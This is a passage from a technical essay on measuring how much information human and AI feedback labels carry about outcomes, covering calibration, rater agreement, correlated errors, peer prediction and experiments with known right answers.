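Here f[L] is the forecast that model f makes after seeing the label, and "inf" means the lowest average loss that any model in 𝒱 can reach. 𝒱 must include the option of ignoring the label, so the information is never negative. If 𝒱 contains every possible model, 𝒱-information is the same as mutual information.

When 𝒱 is limited, usable information and mutual information can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Someone with unlimited computation could decrypt the messages and learn the opponent's plans, but a reader who can't decrypt them learns nothing. Decrypting them creates usable information. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it, processing "can only make existing information more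 usable". As long as 𝒱 includes the option of always predicting the base rate, the usable information about a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed the mutual information.

A low estimate may therefore be due to the model rather than the feedback. If a user writes "great, another broken link", a model that counts positive words will extract little information from it, while one that recognises sarcasm will detect that the output failed. Reports should name the model used for each estimate.

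Xu and colleagues also prove that estimates of 𝒱-information are reliable with enough data, even when they come from the same items as the model's training. The guarantee is loose. One term in the error limit is

$$2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

in nats, where B is the largest size that the logarithm of a forecast probability can have and 1 − 2δ is the confidence level. For 10,000 items, 95 percent confidence, and forecasts between 1 and 99 percent, that term alone is 0.36 bits, about five times the information in the 400 approvals. Separate test items give much better precision. If each item's contribution varied as much as it does in the approval example, the standard error with 10,000 test items would be about 0.004 bits.

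### Limits on certifying large amounts of information

McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that no method can guarantee a large minimum for the mutual information without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method takes N samples and, whatever process generated them, returns a number that is below the true mutual information at least 99 percent of the time. Then for N of 50 or more, the number will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96 percent of the time.

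The proof relies on the difficulty of estimating how many rare values exist. If a sample of N comments contains few repeats, the number of possible comments could be infinite or only some multiple of N². Repeats would be scarce either way, just as a small group of people may have no shared birthdays. A cautious estimate has to allow for the smaller number, and a variable with that many values can carry only about 2 ln N nats of information, plus a constant.

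With 400 samples, the ceiling is 24.5 bits. It doesn't affect the examples so far, because no label can carry more than 1 bit about a yes-or-no outcome. It would matter when certifying that a written critique of a program carries hundreds of bits about the text of the corrected program.

McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating large amounts of information as the difference between two prediction losses, one with the label and one without, as in the comment example. They warn that this difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information. The estimate is too low if the model with the label uses it poorly, and too high if the model without the label predicts poorly. The second error is minor when the model without the label only needs the base rate, which is easy to estimate. It becomes serious when that model has to use more complicated information, such as the full text of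 an output. If the model is badly trained, the estimate will attribute information to the label that was already in the text.

### The cost of misreading a label

Log loss also separates what a label reveals from what people lose by misinterpreting it. Suppose a reader who sees label ℓ gives success a probability of q, when outputs with that label actually succeed with probability p. The reader's average loss on those outputs is

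$$-p\log_2 q-(1-p)\log_2(1-q)=H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q)$$

where

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Averaged over all labels, H(p) becomes the uncertainty that remains once the label is known, which is H(Y) − I(Y;L). So

$$\text{average log loss}=\underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{outcome entropy}}-\underbrace{I(Y;L)}_{\text{information}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[D(p_L\,\|\,q_L)\big]}_{\text{miscalibration penalty}}$$

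Suppose a reader of the 400 labels trusts the raters too much, and treats approval as a 90 percent chance of success and disapproval as a 10 percent chance. The reader loses 0.15 bits on each of the 260 outputs the raters judged correctly and 3.32 bits on each of the 140 they got wrong. The average loss is 1.26 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit the reader would lose by ignoring the labels and giving every output a 50 percent chance of success. The labels removed 0.07 bits of uncertainty, but the reader's overconfidence added 0.33 bits of loss.

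Recalibration replaces the reader's probabilities with the observed frequencies of success, here 62.5 percent after an approval and 31.25 percent after a disapproval. This reduces the loss to 0.93 bits. Even mild overconfidence can cancel the benefit of weak labels. A reader who takes an approval to mean a 75 percent chance of success has a loss of 1.01 bits per approved output, slightly more than the 1 bit from assuming a 50 percent chance.

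The Brier score, an older measure from weather forecasting, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. It splits in the same way:

$$\text{Brier score}=\bar p(1-\bar p)-\mathbb E\big[(p_L-\bar p)^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[(q_L-p_L)^2\big]$$

where p̄ is the base rate. Forecasters call the three terms uncertainty, resolution and reliability. The last name is confusing, because a high value means poor calibration and has nothing to do with how consistently raters label. For the overconfident reader, the two measures give:

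| | Log loss (bits) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty before the label | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| Removed by the label | −0.069 | −0.023 |
| Added by miscalibration | +0.330 | +0.063 |
| Overconfident reader's loss | 1.261 | 0.290 |
| Loss after recalibration | 0.931 | 0.227 |

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) showed that every strictly proper score splits into these three parts. A score is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected result only by stating the probability they actually believe. In practice, log loss and the Brier score differ mainly in how they treat certainty. A reader who takes every approval as a guarantee of success has an infinite log loss after the first approved item fails, while a single item can add at most 1 to a Brier total.

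Recalibration can't add information. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of case, one with a 90 percent chance of the outcome and the other with a 10 percent chance. A forecaster who always says 50 percent is perfectly calibrated but loses 0.53 bits of information per case. Likewise, a platform that has reduced written comments to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can correct the probability it attaches to each thumb, but it can't recover the other information in the comments.

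Combining labels can also undo calibration, so the analyst has to recalibrate the combined forecast. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that an average of calibrated forecasts is generally not calibrated. Suppose two raters with the same error rates as those in the example both approve an output, and their errors are independent. Each approval alone implies a 62.5 percent chance of success, so the average is also 62.5 percent, but the chance of success given both approvals is 73.5 percent.

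With only two labels, recalibration means using the frequency of the outcome under each label as the probability. With a score on a long scale, analysts usually fit a curve that never falls as the score rises, which keeps the items in the same order. In both cases, they should fit the probabilities on some items and measure the loss on others. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that using the same items for both overstates how well recalibrated forecasts will do.

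### What a label adds to other information

For someone who already knows a fact W, such as the blood-test result in the clot example, the conditional mutual information is

$$I(Y;L\mid W)=H(Y\mid W)-H(Y\mid W,L)$$

Suppose that half of the 400 outputs answered easy requests and half answered hard ones. On easy requests, 135 of the 180 approved outputs and 15 of the 20 rejected outputs succeeded, or 75 percent of each group. On hard requests, 15 of the 60 approved outputs and 35 of the 140 rejected outputs succeeded, or 25 percent of each group. These figures add up to the original table, so the label alone still carries 0.069 bits about success. It adds nothing for someone who already knows how hard the request was, because the raters' approvals were related to success only through difficulty.

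The opposite can also happen. If an outcome depends on whether two coins match, either coin alone gives no information about it, but the two together determine it.

Estimating conditional information takes more data. If W has k possible values, the expected excess in the plug-in estimate is k times as large, because the analyst is in effect using k smaller tables. With 400 outputs on 20 topics, the excess would be 0.036 bits, half of the total information the approvals appeared to carry. Lorenz and colleagues found the same problem in simulated brain recordings, where finite samples inflated the estimated information in two signals together more than in either one alone. Without a correction, a second signal therefore appears to add more information than it does. When W is text or a long list of facts, the analyst can compare the held-out log loss of a model given only W with that of a model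 given both W and the label.

### Why bits differ from decision value

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal as the most that it could reduce a decision-maker's expected loss:

$$v(L)=\min_{d}\,\mathbb E\big[\text{loss}(Y,d)\big]-\min_{\delta}\,\mathbb E\big[\text{loss}(Y,\delta(L))\big]$$

The first term is the loss from the best single decision d for all cases, and the second is the loss from the best rule δ for choosing a decision after seeing the label. If the decision is to state a probability and the penalty is log loss, the value equals the mutual information. With other penalties, the two can be very different.

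Suppose a developer gains one unit from using an output that succeeds and loses c units from using one that fails. If c is 1, using every output gains nothing on average, while using only the approved ones gains an average of 0.15 units per output produced. If c is 3, even approved outputs lose on average, so the developer should use none. If c is 0.25, even disapproved outputs gain on average, so the developer should use them all. The labels carry 0.069 bits whatever c is, but they increase the developer's expected gain only when c is between about 0.45 and 1.67, because only then does the best decision depend on the label.

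A signal can also carry information but have no decision value until another signal arrives. Amin and colleagues describe a very rare disease that doctors treat only when they are confident enough of the diagnosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of patients have the disease, doctors treat if the chance exceeds 50 percent, and two independent signs each multiply the odds by 20. One sign raises the chance to 17 percent, which is too low to treat, but both together raise it to 80 percent, so the doctor treats.

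Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, use this approach to measure how much one source of information could improve on someone's existing decisions. If D is the set of decisions, V is the new signal, and R is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows the right probabilities, the complementary information value is

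$$\mathrm{ACIV}(V;D)=R(D,V)-R(D)$$

R(D) is the payoff an ideal reader could achieve by treating people's decisions as evidence, not the payoff those people achieved themselves. People who are overconfident or even consistently wrong can therefore still score well. To estimate the value the signal adds, Guo and colleagues train one model to predict the outcome from the decisions alone and another to predict it from both the decisions and the signal. They then find the best action under each model's predictions and average the difference in payoff.

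Guo and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The outcome was heart dysfunction, as indicated by two blood tests, and the payoff was 1 minus the squared error of a probability forecast. The human labels came from radiologists' written reports, which a program had reduced to positive, negative or uncertain. They trained five AI models on 12,228 images and tested them on another 12,229. The total available value was what an ideal reader could gain from the radiologists' labels and all five models together. Each model added at least 20 percent of that total beyond what the labels provided, and the labels also added some value beyond each model.

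These figures probably understate what the radiologists knew. A written report contains far more information than a label with three possible values, and radiologists write it to describe an image, not to predict a blood test. The result is good evidence that the models could add information to these simplified labels, but weaker evidence that they could add as much for a doctor who has read the full report.

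In a second dataset, 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then after seeing an AI model's prediction. Their initial judgments contained about 15 percent of the total available value, and the AI's predictions contained about 65 percent. The judgments people made after seeing those predictions contained only about 30 percent, so over half of the information they had was missing from their final answers.

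Complementary information therefore limits how much people can improve, and they may not reach that limit. Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 people who estimated house prices and then revised their estimates with help from one of two equally accurate AI models. One model had more complementary information because it used two facts about each house that people couldn't interpret. It reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other model, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was clearly more helpful only when the display highlighted where its extra information came from, reducing errors by 6.9 points compared with 5.3 for the other model.

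### Missing outcomes

All of these methods assume that the recorded outcomes are representative, but people often follow up some items more than others. Suppose the developer checks all 240 approved outputs but only one in five of the disapproved ones, and finds that 10 of those 32 succeeded. A simple count now gives 0.030 bits, less than half the original figure, because the sample contains so few disapprovals. Counting each of the 32 outputs five times restores the original table and estimate, though with more sampling error. This works because the chance of a follow-up depended only on the label, so the success rate for each label is still right.

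Estimating the information directly from recorded outcomes doesn't work if the outcome affects what gets recorded. Suppose users always report failures but report only half of their successes. Approved outputs then appear to succeed 45 percent of the time instead of the true 62.5 percent. The raters' approval rates are still correct, at 75 percent for successes and 45 percent for failures, because approved and disapproved successes go unreported equally often. If the developer can estimate the true base rate separately, they can combine it with those two rates to rebuild the table of labels and outcomes.

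If both the label and the outcome affect what gets recorded, or if some unrecorded fact does, neither repair is safe. In an extreme but common case, nobody ever uses rejected outputs. The developer then knows that 62.5 percent of approved outputs succeeded, but not how many rejected ones would have. The labels carry no information if rejected outputs would have succeeded at the same rate, and 0.38 bits if all of them would have failed. The developer can narrow this range by trying a small random sample of rejected outputs, provided that a failure does no serious harm, but not by collecting more approved ones. Where a failure could do serious harm, analysts can sometimes compare strict and lenient raters who received similar outputs, since the lenient raters approve some outputs that the strict ones would have rejected.

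### Restricted range

A dataset can also have complete outcomes but cover too narrow a range of items. Suppose ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with a later measure of success, which is about 0.21 bits of information if both follow a bell curve. A company then follows up only items with middling ratings, so the spread of ratings is half that of the full set. If the underlying relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among those items falls to 0.28 and the information to about 0.06 bits. The drop occurs because the items that were easiest to tell apart are missing, not because the raters got worse.

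An estimate therefore applies to a particular mix of items. To predict how labels will perform on a different mix, it is better to reuse the rates at which raters approve successes and failures, and combine them with the share of successes in the new mix. Those rates can also change, since raters who approve 45 percent of ordinary failures may approve far more when an earlier filter has removed the obvious ones.

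### Outcomes that the label changes

People usually act on labels, and their actions can change the outcome. Suppose a nurse flags 100 of 1,000 patients as about to deteriorate, and all 100 would do so without treatment. Prompt treatment prevents deterioration in 95 of them. Among the 900 patients who weren't flagged, 45 deteriorate. The rate is 5 percent in both groups, so the flag carries no information about the recorded outcome, even though it was highly informative about what would have happened without treatment. The same problem arises when a moderator removes a harmful post before anyone sees it.

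Labels can also appear more informative than they are. If a website shows approved answers at the top of the page, those answers will help more people because more people see them. A reviewer who knows that an output was approved may be more likely to call it a success. In the breast-screening data described earlier, women who were called back had further tests straight away, while a cancer in a woman who was not called back counted only if it was found within a year. If radiologists missed a slow-growing cancer, the data could therefore record their decision as correct.

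The analyst needs to know what would have happened if people had treated every item the same way, whatever its label. More data of the same kind can't show this, and neither can the corrections for missing outcomes, because the problem can arise even when every outcome is recorded accurately. The most direct way to find out is to choose the action at random, regardless of the label. Balepur and colleagues did this by giving each solver one of the two plans at random, so the less popular plan got a fair test.

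## What agreement between raters does and does not show

Most projects that collect feedback labels have no outcomes to compare them with, so they often check how well raters agree instead. Agreement is evidence of reliability. It can also help estimate the labels' accuracy, but only under an assumption about the raters' errors that often fails.

### How to measure agreement

Suppose two raters judge the same 400 outputs. They both approve 146, both reject 146, and disagree on the other 108, with each approving 54 that the other rejects. Percent agreement is the share of outputs with matching labels, here 292 of 400, or 73 percent.

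Some of these matches would occur even if the raters never read the outputs. Each approves half of them, so two people approving half at random would match half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, removes this chance agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.73-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.46$$

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected from the two raters' approval rates alone. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the amount expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

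Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here the observed disagreement D_o is 0.27, and D_e, the disagreement expected if the 800 labels were paired at random, is just over 0.50, so alpha is also 0.46. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and that on a rating scale it can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. For two raters, alpha and Cohen's kappa differ when the raters have different approval rates, although James treats them as equivalent. If one rater approves 70 percent of outputs and the other 30 percent, the agreement expected by chance is 42 percent under kappa and about 50 percent under alpha, so alpha is lower.

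These statistics are hard to interpret when one category is rare. Suppose two raters check each item for a problem. Each is right 84 percent of the time, whether or not the problem is present, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 73 percent of items, however common the problem is. If half the items have the problem, kappa is 0.46. If only 5 percent do, kappa falls to 0.14. Each rater then flags 19 percent of items, and two people flagging that many at random would agree on 69 percent. The raters are equally skilled in both cases, but their flags are much less useful when the problem is rare, because 78 percent are false alarms.

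In an extreme example from *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three annotators judged the same ten legal citations. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was −0.07, while Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one category dominates, was 0.85. We would get both values if 28 of the 30 votes fell in one category and the two dissenting votes were on different citations. The paper takes the high AC1 as a sign of genuine agreement, but three people who gave the usual answer almost every time without reading the citations would score just as well. Ten citations with so few exceptions also can't establish whether the annotators would recognise a citation that deserved a different answer.

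### How unreliable measurements hide validity

Reliability limits how closely a label can correlate with an outcome. To see why, we can code an approval as 1 and a disapproval as 0, and split each label into two parts. The repeatable part, T_L, is the share of all possible raters who would approve the output. The other part is the difference between the rater's label and that share. The label's reliability, r_L, is the fraction of its variance that comes from the repeatable part, and equals the correlation between two raters' labels.

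We can split the outcome in the same way. If many people worked from one plan, some would succeed and others would fail. The repeatable part, T_Y, is the plan's success rate, and r_Y is the reliability of a single recorded result. If the unrepeatable parts of the label and the outcome are unrelated, then

$$\operatorname{corr}(L,Y)=\operatorname{corr}(T_L,T_Y)\,\sqrt{r_L\,r_Y}\;\le\;\sqrt{r_L\,r_Y}$$

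Measurement error weakens correlations, an effect psychologists call attenuation. The two raters' labels for the 400 outputs correlate at 0.46. With a perfectly reliable outcome measure, either rater's labels could correlate with the outcome at up to √0.46, or 0.68. If the outcome measure's reliability is 0.5, that limit falls to 0.48. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.48 might conclude that the raters were mediocre, even though the repeatable parts of the label and the outcome matched perfectly.

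Better outcome data can therefore make the same labels look much more valid. In the experiment with AI-written plans, about seven people worked from each plan. Suppose one person's result has a reliability of 0.2. The average of seven results then has a reliability of 0.64, and the highest correlation that a single voter's labels could have with the measured outcome rises from 0.30 to 0.54.

The bound is higher for an average of several raters than for a single rater. If raters' labels correlate at 0.46, the average of five has a reliability of 0.81, and its correlation with a perfectly measured outcome can be as high as 0.90. This is one reason training can succeed on labels with low agreement. The bound doesn't hold if the label and the outcome measure share errors. For example, a user in a bad mood may give an answer a low rating and then report that it didn't help.

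### The same agreement with and without accuracy

Consider again the two raters who agree 73 percent of the time. If each is right with probability a and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.73$$

The solution is a = 0.84 (or 0.16, if both are usually wrong). Now suppose an output's length is unrelated to whether it succeeds, but both raters like long outputs. Each approves long outputs and rejects short ones 84 percent of the time, and their lapses are independent. They produce the same table of agreements, but their labels predict success no better than coin tosses.

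| | Independent errors | Shared irrelevant cue |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 73 | 73 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy (percent) | 84 | 50 |
| Information about success, per label (bits) | 0.37 | 0 |

No statistic calculated from the two raters' labels alone can distinguish these cases. Shared cues are easy to find. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes how students grading each other's essays can notice length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance without judging the argument.

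Agreement does set some limits on accuracy. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a single right answer, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 27 percent of such questions, their average accuracy must be between 13.5 and 86.5 percent. Raters who often disagree therefore can't both be highly accurate. High agreement rules out very little, because both raters can be wrong on the same questions.

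Trying to raise agreement can also make labels less valid. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about a team that coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Interruptions made it hard to decide how many times to code an exchange, so the team coded longer stretches of text, expecting better agreement. As a result, a sexual remark that a lawyer repeated three times counted only once, although the researcher believed repetition increases its effect on listeners.

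### How many independent raters a group is worth

Adding raters helps less when their errors are correlated. If each rater's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

This is the variance we would get from a smaller number of independent raters:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

When raters' errors correlate at 0.2, the average of ten raters' labels is about as precise as the average of 3.6 independent raters' labels. A hundred such raters are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so the limit here is 5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits tend to be "remarkably low". The formula applies to averages, so it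 is only a rough guide to majority votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent judges nine AI models were equivalent to when they judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Across three datasets, ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This comparison favours the human labels because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 human annotators, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

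A unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence when raters' errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70 percent of the time. If they erred independently, all 14 would be wrong on about one item in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 in the underlying variable that determined their errors, they were all wrong on about one in 2,000.

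To calculate ρ, we need to know which labels were wrong. The correlation between labels can't replace the correlation between errors, because two perfect raters give identical labels but make no errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) therefore calculates error correlations for AI judges on a calibration set of items with trusted labels.

Some correlation between raters is avoidable. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) cites an experiment showing that when people can see each other's predictions, their predictions become more alike and the group can become less accurate. Having raters work separately prevents this influence, but they may still all favour long answers.

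### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

*Water from Two Rocks* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) considers how to forecast whether startups will succeed using facts about each company and a survey of amateur investors, but no record of which companies succeeded. The paper points out that this requires an assumption about how the two sources relate to success. The usual assumption is conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a company succeeded, one source gives no further information about the other.

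Dawid and Skene used this assumption in 1979 to estimate raters' error rates from their labels alone. Their method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It estimates how often each rater approves apparent successes and apparent failures, then recalculates each item's probability of success, giving more weight to raters with lower estimated error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

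A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose three raters are each equally good at recognising successes and failures, and have accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃. Let v = 2a − 1, so that v is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect rater. If errors are independent, the agreement A between raters i and j satisfies

$$2A_{ij}-1=v_i\,v_j$$

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of items, raters 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and raters 2 and 3 on 62 percent. Then

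$$v_1=\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}}=0.8$$

so the first rater is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 percent for the second and 70 percent for the third. Accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent would fit equally well, so we also have to assume that the raters are usually right. Two raters are not enough, because 73 percent agreement could come from two people who are each right 84 percent of the time, or from one who is always right and one who is right 73 percent of the time.

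The method assumes that raters agree only because their labels track the truth, so it fails if they agree for another reason. Suppose two raters respond only to length, as in the earlier example, while a third ignores length and is right 90 percent of the time. The first two agree on 73 percent of items, and each agrees with the third on 50 percent. The calculation would treat length as the truth and score the third rater as no better than chance, although only the third rater's labels contain any information about success. *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016) proposes scoring annotators by how well other people's labels predict theirs, which could similarly underrate a specialist who alone notices a subtle fault.

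In Kohli's tests with AI judges, Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7 percent of items in one dataset, compared with 72.0 percent for a majority vote. In another dataset, the method was right on 89.5 percent and the majority vote on 88.7 percent.

With four raters, analysts can partly test whether the raters' errors are independent. Four raters form four trios, and if all errors are independent, each trio should imply the same accuracy for any rater it includes. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) applied this test to machine classifiers and found small error correlations when the trios' estimates were consistent and large ones when they weren't. However, if response length influences all four raters and their errors are otherwise independent, the trios will all give the same wrong estimates.

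A safer approach is to design the labelling so that errors are plausibly independent. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) suggests putting measurements that are likely to share errors into the same group, with at least three groups, and requiring independence only between groups. One group might be human annotators who can't see the other labels, since people may make different mistakes from AI models. Analysts can also account for sources of shared error, but only those they have thought of. If they suspect that length sways all the raters, they can compare raters separately on long and short outputs.

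### Paying raters for informative labels

Researchers who study peer prediction look for ways to reward careful, honest labels when nobody can check the answers. Paying raters whenever they agree works poorly, since they can earn the maximum if they all approve everything.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, propose paying each rater for the mutual information between their labels and another rater's. Two raters who approve everything always agree, but they earn nothing because their labels have no mutual information. Raters can't earn more by distorting or randomising their private judgments because, by the data-processing inequality, this can't increase the mutual information with another rater's labels. But a rater who consistently reports the opposite of what they think would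 earn the same as an honest one, because swapping the names of the labels leaves the mutual information unchanged.

When raters can only answer yes or no, we may also need to define an honest answer. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) models raters who form a numerical impression of an item but can only report "high" or "low". They must choose a cutoff, and the payment rule affects which cutoffs they have an incentive to keep.

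The shared information also provides a minimum for how much the labels reveal about the outcome Y, if errors are conditionally independent. The two raters' labels, L₁ and L₂, are then connected only through the outcome, so

$$I(L_1;L_2)\le I(L_1;Y)$$

Two raters who are each right 84 percent of the time share 0.16 bits, and each label carries 0.37 bits about success. The minimum is very loose for weak raters. Two raters like those who approved 240 of 400 outputs in the original example would share only 0.006 bits, although each of their labels carries 0.07 bits about success. Without conditional independence, there is no guaranteed minimum. For example, the raters who both respond to length also share 0.16 bits, but their labels carry no information about success.

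Cues that take little effort to notice also create a problem for the payments. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that a rater who makes no effort learns nothing related to what other raters have noticed. Gao and colleagues point out that a lazy grader can still see how long an essay is. If two graders both approve the longer half of the essays, their ratings share one bit of information per essay, about six times as much as those of two careful graders who are each right 84 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues prove that a payment rule based only on raters' reports cannot guarantee that careful, honest rating earns the most unless its designer already knows how raters' observations are distributed.

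Gao and colleagues recommend having trusted graders, such as teaching assistants, check a random sample of the essays that students grade. Students receive a larger reward for matching the trusted grade on those essays and a fixed reward for the rest. Adding peer prediction increases the number of trusted checks needed, for every applicable method they knew of. The trusted grades can contain errors, but they must be informative about the essays' quality.

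### Raters who disagree with themselves

Asking the same person to label an item twice can help explain why people disagree. If a rater is right 84 percent of the time and makes new errors each time, their two labels will match 73 percent of the time. Two such raters would also agree with each other 73 percent of the time, so random lapses could account for all their disagreement. If people repeat their own labels 95 percent of the time but agree with others only 73 percent of the time, most of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between them.

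Few projects make this comparison. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting such repeat tests, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. Many of those papers involved no labelling, so the share among labelling projects must be higher, but one of the ten researchers Harvey's team interviewed had never heard of anyone checking their own labels this way.

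The interviews also suggest that checks on validity are usually informal. Eight of the ten researchers looked through some labels to see whether they seemed right, generally without documenting what they found. Some considered labels valid if they could train an accurate model on them. None reported checking whether the labels captured something they shouldn't, such as who the annotator was. Several knew that high agreement doesn't imply accuracy but felt they needed high agreement to persuade outsiders. The interviewees were all researchers in North America, so commercial labelling teams may work differently.

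In 2026, researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets that use 100-point scales. One was PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical PRISM exchanges that the same person had rated, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20 percent). One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

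The other dataset, from *PluriHarms* (2026), contains 15,000 ratings by 100 people of how harmful 150 prompts were. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared people's ratings within three pairs of prompts that seemed to make the same request in different words. In 16.7 percent of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between them.

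The researchers then scored each rater's inconsistency by comparing how much their ratings varied among prompts on the same theme with how much they varied within random sets of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. For 18.6 percent of prompts, excluding inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The size of this effect is uncertain, because an appendix counts 17 reversals in simulated panels of five raters, which would be 11 percent if the simulation covered all 150 prompts. Keeping only the less consistent raters reversed 11 verdicts.

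These reversals show that the choice of raters matters, but not that excluding some of them made the verdicts more accurate. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A careful rater who scores mild requests low and severe ones high would therefore look inconsistent on this measure, while a rater who gives every prompt on a theme the same score would look reliable.

### When disagreement is not error

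Everything above about accuracy assumes that each item has one right answer, but sometimes people disagree because they want or value different things. Suppose half of users prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, and each person always votes for the kind that will satisfy them. Two people chosen at random will agree half the time, so kappa is zero. But each vote perfectly predicts which kind will satisfy the voter. If both kinds were equally likely to suit that person before we saw the vote, it gives us one bit of information about which one does. The vote doesn't help predict which kind will satisfy another user chosen at random.

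The harm ratings contain some evidence of lasting differences of this kind. *PluriHarms* reports that raters' education and past experience of toxic content, together with what a prompt described, helped to explain their disagreements. Models also predicted ratings better when they accounted for who was rating. The researchers who measured inconsistency found that personal traits explained almost none of it. This contrast suggests that the disagreements in *PluriHarms* were not all random noise.

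Disagreement between raters can be predictable and still result from error. People without technical training might consistently overlook the danger in a request about reactor controls, and a model could learn to predict this. A rater might also misread the instructions the same way every time. Retesting raters and considering their personal traits can therefore help separate lasting differences from momentary lapses, but neither can show whether a lasting difference is a mistake.

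Whether disagreement between raters indicates an error depends on what the label is meant to predict. If two radiologists disagree about whether a patient has cancer, one of them is wrong, but two users who disagree about whether a reply is offensive may both be accurately reporting how it affected them. This makes it harder to judge toxicity classifiers against a single correct label. When outcomes differ between people, developers need to compare each person's label with what happened to that person, which they can't do if they kept only the majority vote.

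## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Agreement between raters can't reveal the mistakes they all make. Some researchers therefore choose tasks whose answers they can check without the raters, such as writing programs that can be run against a set of tests. They hide the answers from the raters, ask them to judge the outputs, and calculate the share of correct outputs the raters approve (the hit rate) and the share of incorrect outputs they approve (the false positive rate).

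### Confident wording and missed errors

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowd workers gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they liked. Another group checked the same outputs for ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar, acting like a person, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual mistakes, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction.

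Six of the ten error types helped predict the overall scores. Refusals lowered the scores most, while factual mistakes and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects. The other four types appeared in under 1 percent of outputs, too rarely to judge how much raters cared about them. Crowd workers had also identified the errors, so the analysis could not include factual mistakes that they missed.

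The researchers included some outputs that a model had written for a different request. Raters scored these below the output shown alongside them more than 97 percent of the time, so most raters were paying attention. But they also reported more factual mistakes and self-contradictions in these outputs, although neither kind of error depends on the request. A poor first impression apparently affected how they judged specific faults.

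In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Since the instructions might change how many errors the models really made, the researchers checked about 60 outputs in each style themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found errors in these percentages of outputs:

| Style | Factual mistakes: crowd | Factual mistakes: researchers | Misrepresented request: crowd | Misrepresented request: researchers |
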